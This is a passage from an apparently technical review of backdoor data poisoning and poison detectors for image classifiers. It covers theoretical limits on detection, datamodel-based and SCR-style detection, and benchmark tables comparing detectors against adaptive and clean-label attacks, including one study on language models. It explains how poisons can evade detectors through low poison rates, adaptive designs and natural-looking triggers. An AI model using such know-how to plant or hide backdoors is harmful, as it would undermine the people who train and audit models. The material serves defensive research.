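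Other detectors, such as activation clustering and SCAn, are more sensitive to the size of the group. Pan and colleagues found that existing detectors generally performed poorly at both very low poison rates, such as 0.05%, and very high ones, such as 20%. A low rate can therefore help poisons evade many detectors, though the Blended results show that it isn't always enough.

In a large dataset, poisons can be hard to detect both because they are a small share of the data and because there are many of them. If 250 poisons are enough for a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data, adding clean data reduces their share, but each poison still has as many other poisons that can substitute for it. Cluster statistics should then become less sensitive, while the poisons' memorization scores should stay about as low as before.

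False alarms also become a bigger problem when poisons are rare. In Souly and colleagues' largest training sets, about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens came from poisoned documents. A detector that flagged 0.1% of the clean text would flag about 600 clean tokens for every poisoned one, even if it found every poison.

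## The argument that a trigger is just another feature

Each detector described so far catches some attacks and misses others. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a better score alone can't fix this, because a trigger is a feature like any other that a model learns from. A detector can separate poisons from clean samples only if its designers assume something about the data or the attack, and it can fail whenever that assumption is false.

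### The steps of the argument

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a function that takes an input and returns 1 if the input has some property and 0 otherwise. "Has cat ears" is a feature, and so is "has a grey pixel near the bottom right corner". A feature's support is the set of training samples that have the property. Every trigger therefore corresponds to a feature, and the poisons are part of its support.

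Ordinary data already contain features that work like triggers. These features are rare, predict a label, and can change the model's answer when added to an image.

Robust statistics can identify planted points because it starts from a description of the honest data, for instance that they are roughly normally distributed. Researchers have almost no such description of photographs. A defender who discovers that hats predict the label "cat" can't tell from the images alone whether an attacker added the hats or cats in this collection often wear them.

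Every detector therefore needs an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption they make and name a weakness of each.

| Assumption | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Poisons and clean samples form separate groups of representations | Adaptive attacks reduce the separation |
| The trigger is small or has a particular structure | A hat is large but looks natural |
| Poisons do not make the model more accurate on clean samples | Some clean-label poisons may do so |
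| Common features are enough to classify well | Many useful features are rare |

Defences that guarantee protection against any attack below a certain size make the last assumption. They can keep the model accurate only if the guarantee is limited to small numbers of poisons.

Newer guarantees also depend on assumptions. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes a test for image-text data that limits the share of poisons it misses. The limit holds only if the poisons under test come from the same distribution as a reference set of poisons, so it might not cover an unfamiliar attack.

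### Hats, tennis balls and other natural triggers

To show that a trigger can look like a plausible feature, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat images in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify images from other classes as cats when the researchers added a hat. In their other example, which needs no poisoning, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". Earlier research found that antlers similarly make CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

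The examples differ in how much they support the argument. Antlers are good evidence of a deer, and a picture with a tennis ball does show a tennis ball, so in both cases the model is applying a sensible rule to an odd picture. A hat is poor evidence of a cat outside the altered dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues did not run any detector on the hats, so the example shows that such an attack is possible, but not that existing methods would miss it. However, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* reports that defences that look for small or local anomalies often fail against accessories and background objects.

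*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) searched for more candidates in ImageNet and Open Images, another large image collection. It looked for objects that often appear alongside objects of other classes, and kept only those with at least 50 suitable images in each of five or more classes. Many remained even after it excluded triggers related to people. Potential triggers are therefore common in real photographs, but an object that appears with many classes need not predict any one of them.

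*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined unpoisoned models rather than datasets and found triggers of the same form as planted ones. In one image classifier, natural triggers changed the answer from "cat" to "bird" for every cat image tested. But a trigger found by searching a model may not correspond to any group of training images, so this is stronger evidence that backdoor-like behaviour can occur without an attack than that clean data contain samples resembling poisons.

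### Intent and provenance

The hats differ from an ordinary feature because an attacker put them there on purpose, but the images don't contain that difference. Two datasets could be identical even though an attacker pasted the hats into one and the cats' owners chose the hats in the other. A detector that reads only the dataset has to give both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them.

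*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that learn to control equipment from recorded measurements. Any detector that declares some attack-free dataset safe will also declare some poisoned dataset safe. Knowing the maximum number of corrupted measurement channels does not remove the problem. The defender needs a further assumption, such as that a long enough part of the recording is free of attacks.

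Provenance, the record of where each sample came from, can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one. If every cat in a hat came from one new contributor, the defender has a reason for suspicion that no score based on the images could provide. Someone investigating an attack needs to know whether the trigger was planted. But a defender who only wants a model that is hard to manipulate may want to remove natural triggers as well, since anyone can hold up a tennis ball. Removing useful natural features would make the model less accurate.

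Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define a trigger without reference to intent, as a change that doesn't affect the true label. For example, a grey pixel doesn't turn a plane into a bird. This definition separates triggers from features that define a class, but not from accidental correlations, because a naturally occurring hat doesn't change the true label either. Applying the definition also requires knowing the true labels.

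Their theory does suggest a difference between strange triggers and familiar ones. They prove that a backdoor is possible only if the type of model has spare capacity, meaning it can give arbitrary answers on some extra set of inputs without changing its answers on ordinary data. They call this memorization capacity, which is unrelated to the memorization score of a sample. A linear classifier with d dimensions has a capacity of at least d − s if the data use only s of them.

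The theory covers attacks that don't change the model's answers on ordinary data. It therefore fits a trigger such as a mark in a part of the image that is never used in clean data. It fits a hat less well, because dogs sometimes wear hats in clean data, and their correct labels contradict the attacker's rule. So a defender may recognise a strange trigger more easily than a familiar one.

Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering out poisons and training a backdoor-resistant model are nearly equivalent problems, but only if the defender knows every change that could serve as a trigger. A defender doesn't know this when the trigger could be anything, such as a hat or a single pixel.

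### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) turns the general claim into a theorem. In its setup, clean samples follow a distribution P₀ and poisons follow another, P_b. A training set of N independent samples is equally likely to come entirely from P₀ or from a mixture of the two, and the detector has to decide which.

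The detector succeeds only if its error rate stays below a chosen limit for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b. To exclude pairs too similar to tell apart, the theorem requires the two distributions to be at least 1 − β apart in total variation distance. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same sample, so a small β means poisons differ greatly from clean data.

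Even so, if the number of possible samples is infinite, no detector can guarantee a lower error rate than a coin flip. This remains true if the detector knows P₀ exactly. If there are |X| possible samples and the permitted error rate is e, the detector needs at least about

√(β · |X| · log(1/(2e)))

training samples when |X| is large. With β = 0.001 and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is about 10³⁶⁹⁷ for images the size of those in CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is only in the tens.

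An invented example helps explain these enormous numbers. Suppose that all possible images are equally likely in clean data, and that the attacker draws poisons from a secret thousandth of them. The two distributions are then 0.999 apart, close to the maximum. But every poison could have been a clean image, and there are so many possible images that none is likely to appear twice. A defender who doesn't know the secret set therefore can't tell the poisons from clean images.

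A model couldn't learn a trigger from this secret set either. Under the theorem, any large enough difference between the distributions counts as a backdoor, whether or not it would affect a model, so some of the cases that make detection impossible are harmless. Pichler and colleagues also give a simple example of an attack that does work. An attacker who knows which statistic the detector checks can change a classifier's behaviour without changing that statistic's distribution. In their demonstration, poisons made up half of the 150 samples, but the test returned a p-value of 0.24, which is no evidence of an attack.

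*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* describes a limit on how secret a working trigger can be. It covers attacks in which the model can learn the attacker's rule only from the labels of poisoned data. If the model succeeds, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule too, by repeating the training.

Experiments with four language models matched this prediction. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a sequence of numbers, the attacked models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. When it depended on secret weights for every position, both groups of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. Other researchers have built backdoors that are cryptographically hard to recover, but by other means, such as setting the model's weights directly.

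The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples with and without the trigger and knows which are which. In practice, getting those examples is most of the problem, so the result does not show how to find poisons in an unlabeled mixture.

### What trusted data can change

The lower bound from Pichler and colleagues holds even for a defender who knows the clean distribution perfectly, so it doesn't depend on the number of trusted clean samples. This doesn't make trusted data useless, because the theorem concerns universal detectors, which must work for all clean distributions and all attacks. The researchers also prove that, for some families of distributions, a defender can learn from clean samples how to recognise data from elsewhere. With enough clean samples, that defender can do almost as well as one who knows both distributions.

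It is an open question whether this applies to photographs with unknown triggers. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that triggered inputs may overlap substantially with clean ones, so a general method for finding unusual data may not be enough. Comparing a new dataset with a trusted set that has few hats could show that the new one has too many cats in hats, but not whether someone planted them.

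In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion from Pichler and colleagues. They prove that any effective attack, as they define it, is detectable if the defender knows the data source was once clean. They assume that clean data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the samples is equally likely. Their test runs in a reasonable time and does better than guessing, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In experiments on CIFAR and traffic signs, its error rates were within 1.2 percentage points of the best existing detector's.

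The two theorems are compatible because they concern different guarantees. Pichler and colleagues require a single error limit to hold for every attack, including changes that would not affect a model. Esfandiari and colleagues consider only attacks that work, and they guarantee only that results will be better than chance, which may be of little use when poisons are rare. They acknowledge that their framework excludes attacks that add samples to create a false correlation.

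Another way to get a guarantee is to restrict the trigger. *CBD* (2023) describes a detector that uses a small validation set to decide whether a model contains a backdoor. For random triggers below a fixed size, a limit that would exclude most hats, it guarantees detection of 98% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10, with a 6% false positive rate, and 40% on Tiny ImageNet, with a 10% false positive rate.

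Defences that rely on trusted data also need that data to be clean. According to *SAGE* (2026), existing defences require from 100 verified examples to 20% of the training set. It cites tests in which the performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. With one of them, a single poison among 100 trusted images made the results worse than a random baseline.

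### The strongest feature

Since an assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one that they can connect to the success of the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Their definition of strength uses g(k), the model's average margin on left-out samples with a feature when k other samples with that feature are in the training data. The strength at k is

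s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more such sample helps the model with the others. Images of a rare dog breed are a strong feature in this sense, because each additional example quickly improves the model's predictions for that breed. Images with sky in them are a weak feature.

The formal assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of supporting samples, p. Specifically, if each model trains on a random share r of the data, the trigger's strength at k = r · p must exceed that of each other feature by some positive amount δ.

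The researchers justify this on the grounds that every successful attack needs a rise from g(0) to g(p). The average slope of the curve is (g(p) − g(0))/p, and the strength must be at least that large at some point. But that point need not be at r · p, and it wasn't in the saturated attack with 5% of the images poisoned. The argument also doesn't rule out a stronger natural feature.

Khaddaj and colleagues answer that a stronger natural feature would make a more effective trigger, so a defence couldn't be expected to flag the planted trigger first. This fits their view that triggers are just features, but it is less reassuring for a defender, who might delete the tennis ball images and leave the poisons in place.

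### Datamodels and groups of poisons

To find the strongest feature, the defender has to measure how the training samples affect one another. Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which predict a trained network's output from which samples were in its training set. Each image z has a vector w_z with one weight per training sample. The predicted margin on z is the sum of the weights for the samples in the training set.

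Adding up the effects of individual training samples can predict how a neural network behaves after training. *Datamodels* (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 by predicting the margins for new random subsets of the training data and comparing them with the averages of 100 networks trained on each subset. The match was nearly perfect. The predictions are for averages over many runs and subsets of a given size, so they don't imply that a sample has the same effect at every subset size.

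The weights for all the images form a large table. Most unrelated images have little effect on each other. Poisons help the model predict the labels of other poisons, so the weights between them are higher as a group, even though each individual effect may be small.

For each member of a proposed group, the detector calculates the average effect of the group's samples on that member, minus the average effect of all the other samples. The average of these differences over the members approximates the strength of the feature they share. Suppose there are three poisons and three clean images, each poison raises the margin of every poison, including itself, by 0.5, and all other effects are 0.1. The group of three poisons scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If a clean image replaces one of the poisons, the score falls to about 0.09.

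Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring group of size p is exactly the set of poisons if their assumption holds and the datamodels are accurate enough compared with δ. These conditions are demanding because, under their definition, any set of p distinct images is the support of some feature, including the set of poisons with one swapped for a clean image. With 750 poisons and the same kind of simple effects, this swap would lower the score by only about 0.3%. The researchers note that one would want to limit the definition to a class of valid features.

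The exact search is also too slow. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version, and the defender doesn't know p. The practical detector therefore starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this raises the score. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images, then ranks each image by how often it ended up in a final group, giving more weight to small groups. The theoretical guarantee does not cover this shortcut.

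### Results in eight settings

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks for each. They removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in attack 2, and retrained. The AUROC column shows how well the scores separated poisons from clean images. Arrows separate the results before and after removal.

| Attack | Poison rate | AUROC | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
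|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 94.3 | 19.9% → 85.1% | 87.9% → 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 92.3 | 12.9% → 83.1% | 96.4% → 1.4% | 3.3 |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 74.4 | 49.6% → 84.1% | 50.5% → 1.2% | 1.6 |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 80.2 | 10.7% → 83.7% | 99.2% → 2.3% | 1.6 |
| 5. Clean-label, distorted images | 1.5% | 93.4 | 75.6% → 83.7% | 15.7% → 0.9% | 3.1 |
| 6. Clean-label, distorted images | 5% | 93.2 | 41.9% → 84.8% | 58.6% → 0.8% | 2.2 |
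| 7. Clean-label, undistorted images | 5% | 91.1 | 71.7% → 84.0% | 26.1% → 3.6% | 2.8 |
| 8. Clean-label, undistorted images | 10% | 95.5 | 52.1% → 84.7% | 50.6% → 3.4% | 2.1 |

The defence reduced the success rate to below 4% in every setting, and the retrained networks were nearly as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones. Some of the attacks were weak to begin with, particularly attack 5. For attack 2, the saturated case, the researchers used datamodels from 30% subsets.

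The scores were better at stopping the attacks than at identifying poisons. In attack 3, 750 images were poisons but the defence removed 5,000, so at least 85% of the removed images were clean. The AUROC of 74.4 suggests that many poisons ranked too low for removal, though apparently too few remained to keep the backdoor working. When the researchers used the same datamodels with the true list of poisons, the AUROC for this attack was 98.0. The datamodels therefore contained most of the information needed to identify the poisons, but the search failed to recover it.

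The result for attack 8 is hard to interpret because its poisons would make up the whole target class. Removing most of them should have left few examples of that class to learn from, but clean accuracy fell by only 2.1 points.

A defence called Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which assumes that poisons don't help with clean data, did better than the strongest-feature detector against the first six attacks, leaving the networks more accurate on both clean and triggered images. Over all eight attacks, it reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the strongest-feature detector. But attacks 7 and 8 still succeeded 9.9% and 26.1% of the time. Their poisons are ordinary pictures of the target class with a trigger added, so they probably do help the model with clean data. This fits the claim that a detector fails when its assumption is false.

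The comparison with SPECTRE is less informative. SPECTRE barely affected attack 1, leaving a success rate of 87.7%, although Qi and colleagues found that it removed at least 96% of the poisons from six earlier attacks. The two studies used different networks and attacks, so these results may not show how well SPECTRE works in general.

### Cost, natural features and adaptive attackers

Training 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors for each attack. This was feasible because each network trained in about 40 seconds. For a model that takes an hour to train on one processor, the same number of runs would need more than 11 years of processor time. These runs supply only the datamodels, and the guarantee also requires the exact search for the highest-scoring group. Esfandiari and colleagues call the average running time of that search "entirely prohibitive".

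The tests also don't show what happens when a natural feature is stronger than the trigger. All eight used CIFAR-10, so they didn't include the hats or tennis balls from ImageNet. Every dataset also contained poisons. A rule that always removes the top 10% would remove 10% of a clean dataset. Pichler and colleagues criticise almost all published defences for not reporting false positives on clean models.

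None of the eight attacks was adaptive. Khaddaj and colleagues have some reason to expect their assumption to hold up better than latent separability, because an attack needs its trigger to have a strong effect but doesn't need its poisons to form a separate cluster. *TraceGuard* (2026) makes a similar case for detectors based on properties that an attacker can't suppress without substantially weakening the attack. But attack 2's measured strength was close to zero on half-size subsets, so a strong backdoor does not guarantee a strong feature where the defender measures it.

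## What newer detectors find in the same poisons

Poisons that one detector misses may be easy for another to detect. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a comparison of SCR and eight other detectors on the same poisons. They used twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of these on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The other three, all clean-label, never reached a success rate of 80% on those two datasets.

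SCR found at least 98% of the poisons in all 30 cases. On every dataset, each of the other eight detectors found less than 80% of the poisons from at least one attack. But in every case, at least one of those eight found more than 95%. So every attack's poisons looked unusual under at least one measurement, although a defender wouldn't know in advance which detector to trust. In two cases on Tiny ImageNet, the older detector that found the most poisons also flagged at least a third of the clean images.

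### Subtracting what trusted images explain

SCR starts from the same kind of representations as the clustering methods. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and collects some trusted images, 30 per class by default. For an image labeled "bird", SCR looks for the mixture of trusted birds that best matches the image's representation h, and subtracts it:

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ, where every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1.

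The hⱼ are the representations of the trusted bird images. For each image, SCR chooses the weights αⱼ to make the remainder r as small as possible, with a penalty for relying too heavily on a few trusted images.

The remainder is whatever the trusted birds can't account for. A clean image can also have a large remainder, because 30 birds don't cover every kind of bird, so SCR checks whether many remainders in a class point in the same direction. It models them as two groups, one centred on zero and one centred on an unknown shift u, and estimates u from the data. If u is much longer in one class than in the others, SCR scores each image in that class by how far its remainder extends along u and flags those that score well above the trusted images.

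Suppose again that each representation is a point on a plane. The trusted birds lie on a vertical line from (0, −6) to (0, 6), and the trigger moves every poison two units to the right of that line. For a poison at (2, 4), the closest mixture is (0, 4), so its remainder is (2, 0). A poison at (2, −5) has the same remainder. An odd but clean bird at (0, 9) lies beyond the trusted birds, so its closest mixture is (0, 6) and its remainder is (0, 3). The clean bird has the largest remainder of the three, but the poisons' remainders share a direction, and along that direction the poisons score 2 and the clean bird scores 0.

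### What the other detectors measure

Confusion Training is designed to make a model forget everything except the trigger. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues, several of whom also designed the adaptive attacks, train a model on the suspect data together with trusted images that have random wrong labels. These mislabeled images carry more weight than the suspect data, and their labels change at every step so the model can't memorize them. The model loses, for example, the connection between birds and the label "bird". But the trusted images don't contain the trigger, so their wrong labels don't break the connection between the trigger and its target class. After a separate step selects which classes to search, the detector flags images whose labels the model can still predict.

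*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents AGPD, which uses gradients with respect to the model's activations instead of its weights. These gradients show how an image's activations would have to change to raise the raw score of its label. Like renormalized influence estimates, AGPD uses only a gradient's direction, not its length. The model gives marked planes and real birds the same label from very different inputs, so their gradients should point in different directions. AGPD looks for a class whose gradients are unusually spread out, then flags images whose gradients point away from that of a trusted image. For the Blended attack, the silhouette score for the separation between poisoned and clean images was 0.49 for activations and 0.70 for gradients, each measured in the layer that separated them best.

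*FLARE* needs no trusted images. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that the layer where poisons separate from clean data varies between attacks, so FLARE collects the most abnormal activations from all the hidden layers. It leaves out some of the last layers if the clean classes are too far apart there. It then divides the whole dataset into two clusters and flags the one that holds together better as the clustering becomes stricter.

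*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) switches off random parts of the trained network and checks whether its answers change. In experiments with two attacks on CIFAR-10, with a suitable setting, this changed about 80% of the answers for clean images but almost none for poisons. The method therefore flags images with unusually stable predictions.

The comparison also included Beatrix, which looks for unusual combinations of activations, and a newer version called SAM-Beatrix. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly a trigger changes the parts of the network that respond to it most. Across several attacks, detectors and poison rates, this effect had a correlation of 0.71 with detection performance. SAM-Beatrix therefore uses a training method that strengthens the trigger's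 effect, which makes the poisons easier to find without changing the data.

### One adaptive attack under nine detectors

Results differed widely for Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep poisons mixed with clean representations. The table gives the share of poisons found, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged. The poison rate was 1% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

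| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 90.4% / 21.5% | 9.6% / 1.2% | 3.0% / 3.6% |
| SCAn | Missed the class | Missed the class | Missed the class |
| Beatrix | 40.8% / 3.7% | 13.6% / 3.8% | 7.0% / 5.3% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 64.0% / 5.0% | 78.6% / 5.1% | 29.3% / 5.0% |
| FLARE | 1.0% / 9.9% | 0.2% / 1.0% | 0% / 0.5% |
| AGPD | 97.0% / 0.2% | 94.2% / 1.1% | 97.7% / 33.4% |
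| Confusion Training | 0% / 5.6% | 98.6% / 0.4% | 85.0% / 3.9% |
| SPECTRE | 83.4% / 0.2% | 17.2% / 0.8% | 56.0% / 0.1% |
| SCR | 98.6% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 0.6% | 98.7% / 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10, AGPD and SCR found nearly all the poisons, while FLARE and Confusion Training found almost none. On CIFAR-100, Confusion Training found 98.6% of the poisons, but PSBD's detection rate fell from 90.4% to 9.6%. The attack's design alone can't explain these reversals.

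FLARE probably failed because it flagged one ordinary class as the poisons. It flagged 9.9% of the clean images on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, and a single class makes up 10%, 1% and 0.5% of these datasets. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a clean class can also form a tight cluster. FLARE's failure is therefore poor evidence that the poisons had ordinary activations, because the detector may never have compared them with the clean images in their own class.

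Confusion Training may have failed in a similar way, because it can't find any poisons if it selects the wrong class to search. Over the 30 cases, it found either none of the poisons or more than three-quarters of them, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. SCAn does have this weakness. Yuan and colleagues report that it found 99.2% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the data was poisoned. But across eight attacks at a 1% poison rate, it identified the target class in fewer than 20% of models.

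SPECTRE's 83.4% on CIFAR-10 is also much higher than the 6.9% in the original test of the attack. Yang and colleagues used 500 poisons instead of 150, and a larger group is easier for SPECTRE to find. The network may matter too. Qi and colleagues found that these poisons separated much more clearly from clean images in a standard ResNet-18 than in a network with about a fortieth as many weights. The attack may therefore have seemed undetectable in the original test partly because of the small number of poisons or the choice of network. But SPECTRE found only 17.2% of the poisons on CIFAR-100.

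The two Beatrix rows show how much the trained model affects the result. On CIFAR-100, changing the training method raised the share of poisons found from 13.6% to 78.6%, with only slightly more false alarms. But for the ordinary Blended attack on CIFAR-10, the share fell from 96.2% to 72.8%.

### A clean-label attack that overlaps clean data

The clean-label attack BAAT uses meaningful attributes of an image as triggers instead of an added patch. Yang and colleagues used it to poison 500 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class. When they projected the representations onto two dimensions, the poisons and clean images overlapped. After SCR's subtraction, the two groups separated more clearly, and the detector found every poison while flagging 2.4% of the clean images in the dataset.

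The original representations contained some sign of the poisons, despite the overlap in the two-dimensional view. SPECTRE, which also examines representations without comparing them to trusted images, found 97% of these poisons and flagged almost no clean images. It was given the class and the number of poisons, but that information wouldn't have helped if the poisoned and clean images had been indistinguishable. The two-dimensional view had probably left out the direction that separated them.

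Two other detectors, Confusion Training and AGPD, had opposite results on BAAT and Adaptive-Blend. Confusion Training found all the BAAT poisons on CIFAR-10 but none of the Adaptive-Blend poisons. AGPD found none of the BAAT poisons and 97% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons. A poison that is easy to detect from what a model can still predict after Confusion Training may therefore be hard to detect from the direction of its gradients, and vice versa.

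PSBD flagged only one of the 500 BAAT poisons on CIFAR-10 (0.2%), but 26.4% of the clean images. If the poisons had scored like clean images, it would have flagged about 132 of them. The model's predictions must therefore have been less stable for the poisons than for many clean images, which is the opposite of what PSBD assumes. Two other clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 produced the same pattern. A detector can thus have a low true positive rate even when poisons and clean images score very differently, if it flags the wrong end of the scale.

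### Individual and shared deviation

Yang and colleagues also changed one part of SCR at a time to see which parts mattered. The table again gives the share of poisons found and the share of clean images flagged, averaged over all attacks on each dataset.

| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Subtracts the average trusted image | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.01% | 44.4% / 0.04% |
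| Subtracts the nearest trusted image | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Scores the size of the remainder | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.02% | 25.5% / 0.03% |
| Searches every class | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

Scoring images by the size of their remainders, instead of by how far the remainders extend in the shared direction, cut detection to between 16% and 70%. Many poisons were evidently too close to their clean matches to stand out individually. This version also flagged fewer clean images, so part of the drop may come from a stricter threshold.

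A poison can be ordinary in size but unusual in direction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a remainder has 400 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 among clean images. Clean remainders then have a typical length of 20, and most are within about 0.7 of that. If the trigger shifts every poison by 5 in one direction, the typical length of a poison's remainder rises only to about 20.6, so most poisons fall within the normal range. But along that direction, the poisons are on average five standard deviations from the clean mean.

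The defender can find that direction only because many poisons share it. A single poison with the same shift would be just as far from the clean images, but the defender would have no way to distinguish its direction from the 399 others.

The choice of what to subtract mattered less on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets. Subtracting the same average image from every member of a class still found 90.5% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, but only 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Subtracting only the nearest trusted image worked much worse, perhaps because the details of one photograph add as much variation as they remove.

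### Shared directions in clean data

Searching every class barely changed the share of poisons found, but SCR then flagged roughly half of all clean images, even though its threshold is meant to leave about 99% of clean images in each class unflagged. A shared direction can come from ordinary variation. For example, birds photographed against the sky might all differ from the trusted birds in the same way.

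Yang and colleagues add that some of the shared directions in clean classes may come from the estimation itself. SCR estimates the direction from the same images it judges, so it can pick up accidental patterns that the trusted images lack. A shared direction is not enough to identify poisons, so SCR also requires the direction to be unusually strong compared with other classes. With this check, SCR flagged no images in the clean versions of the three datasets.

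The check also makes the false positive rate look lower than it is within the target class. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 0.43% is about 210 clean images per attack. If they all came from the target class, as SCR's design suggests, the detector flagged about two-fifths of that class's 500 original images. The same calculation gives about a fifth of the class on CIFAR-10 and nearly half on Tiny ImageNet. So within the target class, the shared direction separates poisons from clean images less cleanly than the overall rates suggest.

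When the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate fell below 1% on average on all three datasets. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of what it was after removing only the true poisons. Accuracy fell more on the target class, to 86.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.9% after removing only the poisons. Removing the same number of images from each class at random reduced target-class accuracy to 74.8%, so SCR's false alarms were less harmful than their number implies, mainly because random removal left most of the poisons in place.

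### The same detectors in other studies

Confusion Training performed far better against Adaptive-Blend in tests by its developers, Qi and colleagues, than in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Qi and colleagues found 96.2% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 3.5%, using 2,000 trusted images. Yang and colleagues found none using 300. The smaller number of trusted images can't explain this, because Qi and colleagues still found 92.7% with just 250, although the false positive rate rose to 21.4%. Both groups used a ResNet-18. However, the method is sensitive to its settings, and Qi and colleagues saw it fail frequently with two other networks, even after tuning it for each.

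FLARE's developers, Hou and colleagues, also reported much better results. They found 92.1% of the poisons from the other adaptive attack, Adaptive-Patch, but they poisoned 10% of the data. When they lowered the rate to 2% for five non-adaptive attacks, FLARE still found nearly all the poisons. At 1%, Yang and colleagues found 97.8% of the poisons from Blended but only 7.0% of those from BadNets. A group of 500 poisons may be too small for FLARE to separate from ten natural clusters of 5,000, though this can't be the full explanation, because FLARE also failed against some attacks at 5%.

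Hou and colleagues independently tested Confusion Training. The method found at least 98% of the poisons from seven attacks that use one target class, but none from a clean-label attack. Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both report that it detected the same attack perfectly. Hou and colleagues used a 10% poison rate, at which the target class would contain no clean images to compare the poisons with.

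Their tests also included attacks with more than one target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model label each class as the next one, so it calls a marked plane a car and a marked car a bird. Confusion Training found at most 15.5% of these poisons on CIFAR-10, while FLARE found at least 95.8%. The model has to recognise both the object and the trigger to follow the attacker's rule, so when Confusion Training destroys its ability to recognise objects, it probably destroys the backdoor as well. FLARE's developers ran these tests, and they had an interest in finding attacks that defeat competing detectors.

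Comparisons between detectors are often this sensitive to the setup. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% tested their methods on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST. Few used clean-label attacks, and almost none considered attackers who knew about the defence. In its own experiments, which numbered more than 3,000, the effectiveness of representative defences varied substantially with the dataset, network and attack. Nearly 60% of the defences in the review work on models after training, so the findings apply only partly to detectors that search the data.

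### Conditions for SCR's results

No other research group seems to have published a test of SCR yet. Its results also depend on trusted data that a defender may not have. Thirty images per class is 0.6% of CIFAR-10, but 6% of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have many more classes. Detection worsened with far fewer trusted images and improved little with more than 30 per class. A poisoned image in the trusted set could also cause SCR to miss the trigger.

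Most of the attacks poisoned between 1% and 5% of the data, and the smallest used 50 poisons. SCR needs enough poisons to estimate their shared direction, so it may not work against backdoors that need only a few. Yang and colleagues also considered only attacks with a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class would contain poisons, so no class would necessarily stand out. AGPD had the same problem, so Yuan and colleagues added a fixed limit on how spread out a class's gradients may be, regardless of the other classes. With this limit, AGPD found more than 97% of the poisons in two all-to-all attacks.

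All three datasets in the comparison have classes of equal size, which is rare outside benchmarks. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made nine of MNIST's ten classes smaller and added poisons to the large one. Activation clustering found 61.8% of the poisons when the large class was twice the size of the others, 31.5% at 100 times, and 0.1% at 200 times. They argue that methods based on whole classes become unreliable because small classes provide too little data. SCR compares the strength of shifts between classes, so it might have the same difficulty. Judging images one at a time doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. SCALE-UP does this by checking how stable each image's prediction is when the pixels become brighter, and its detection rate also fell to 0.1% at the most extreme imbalance.

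## Two explanations: a learned rule or a faulty measurement

There are two common ways to explain why poisons score as ordinary, and each can be written as a short argument. The learned-rule argument is:

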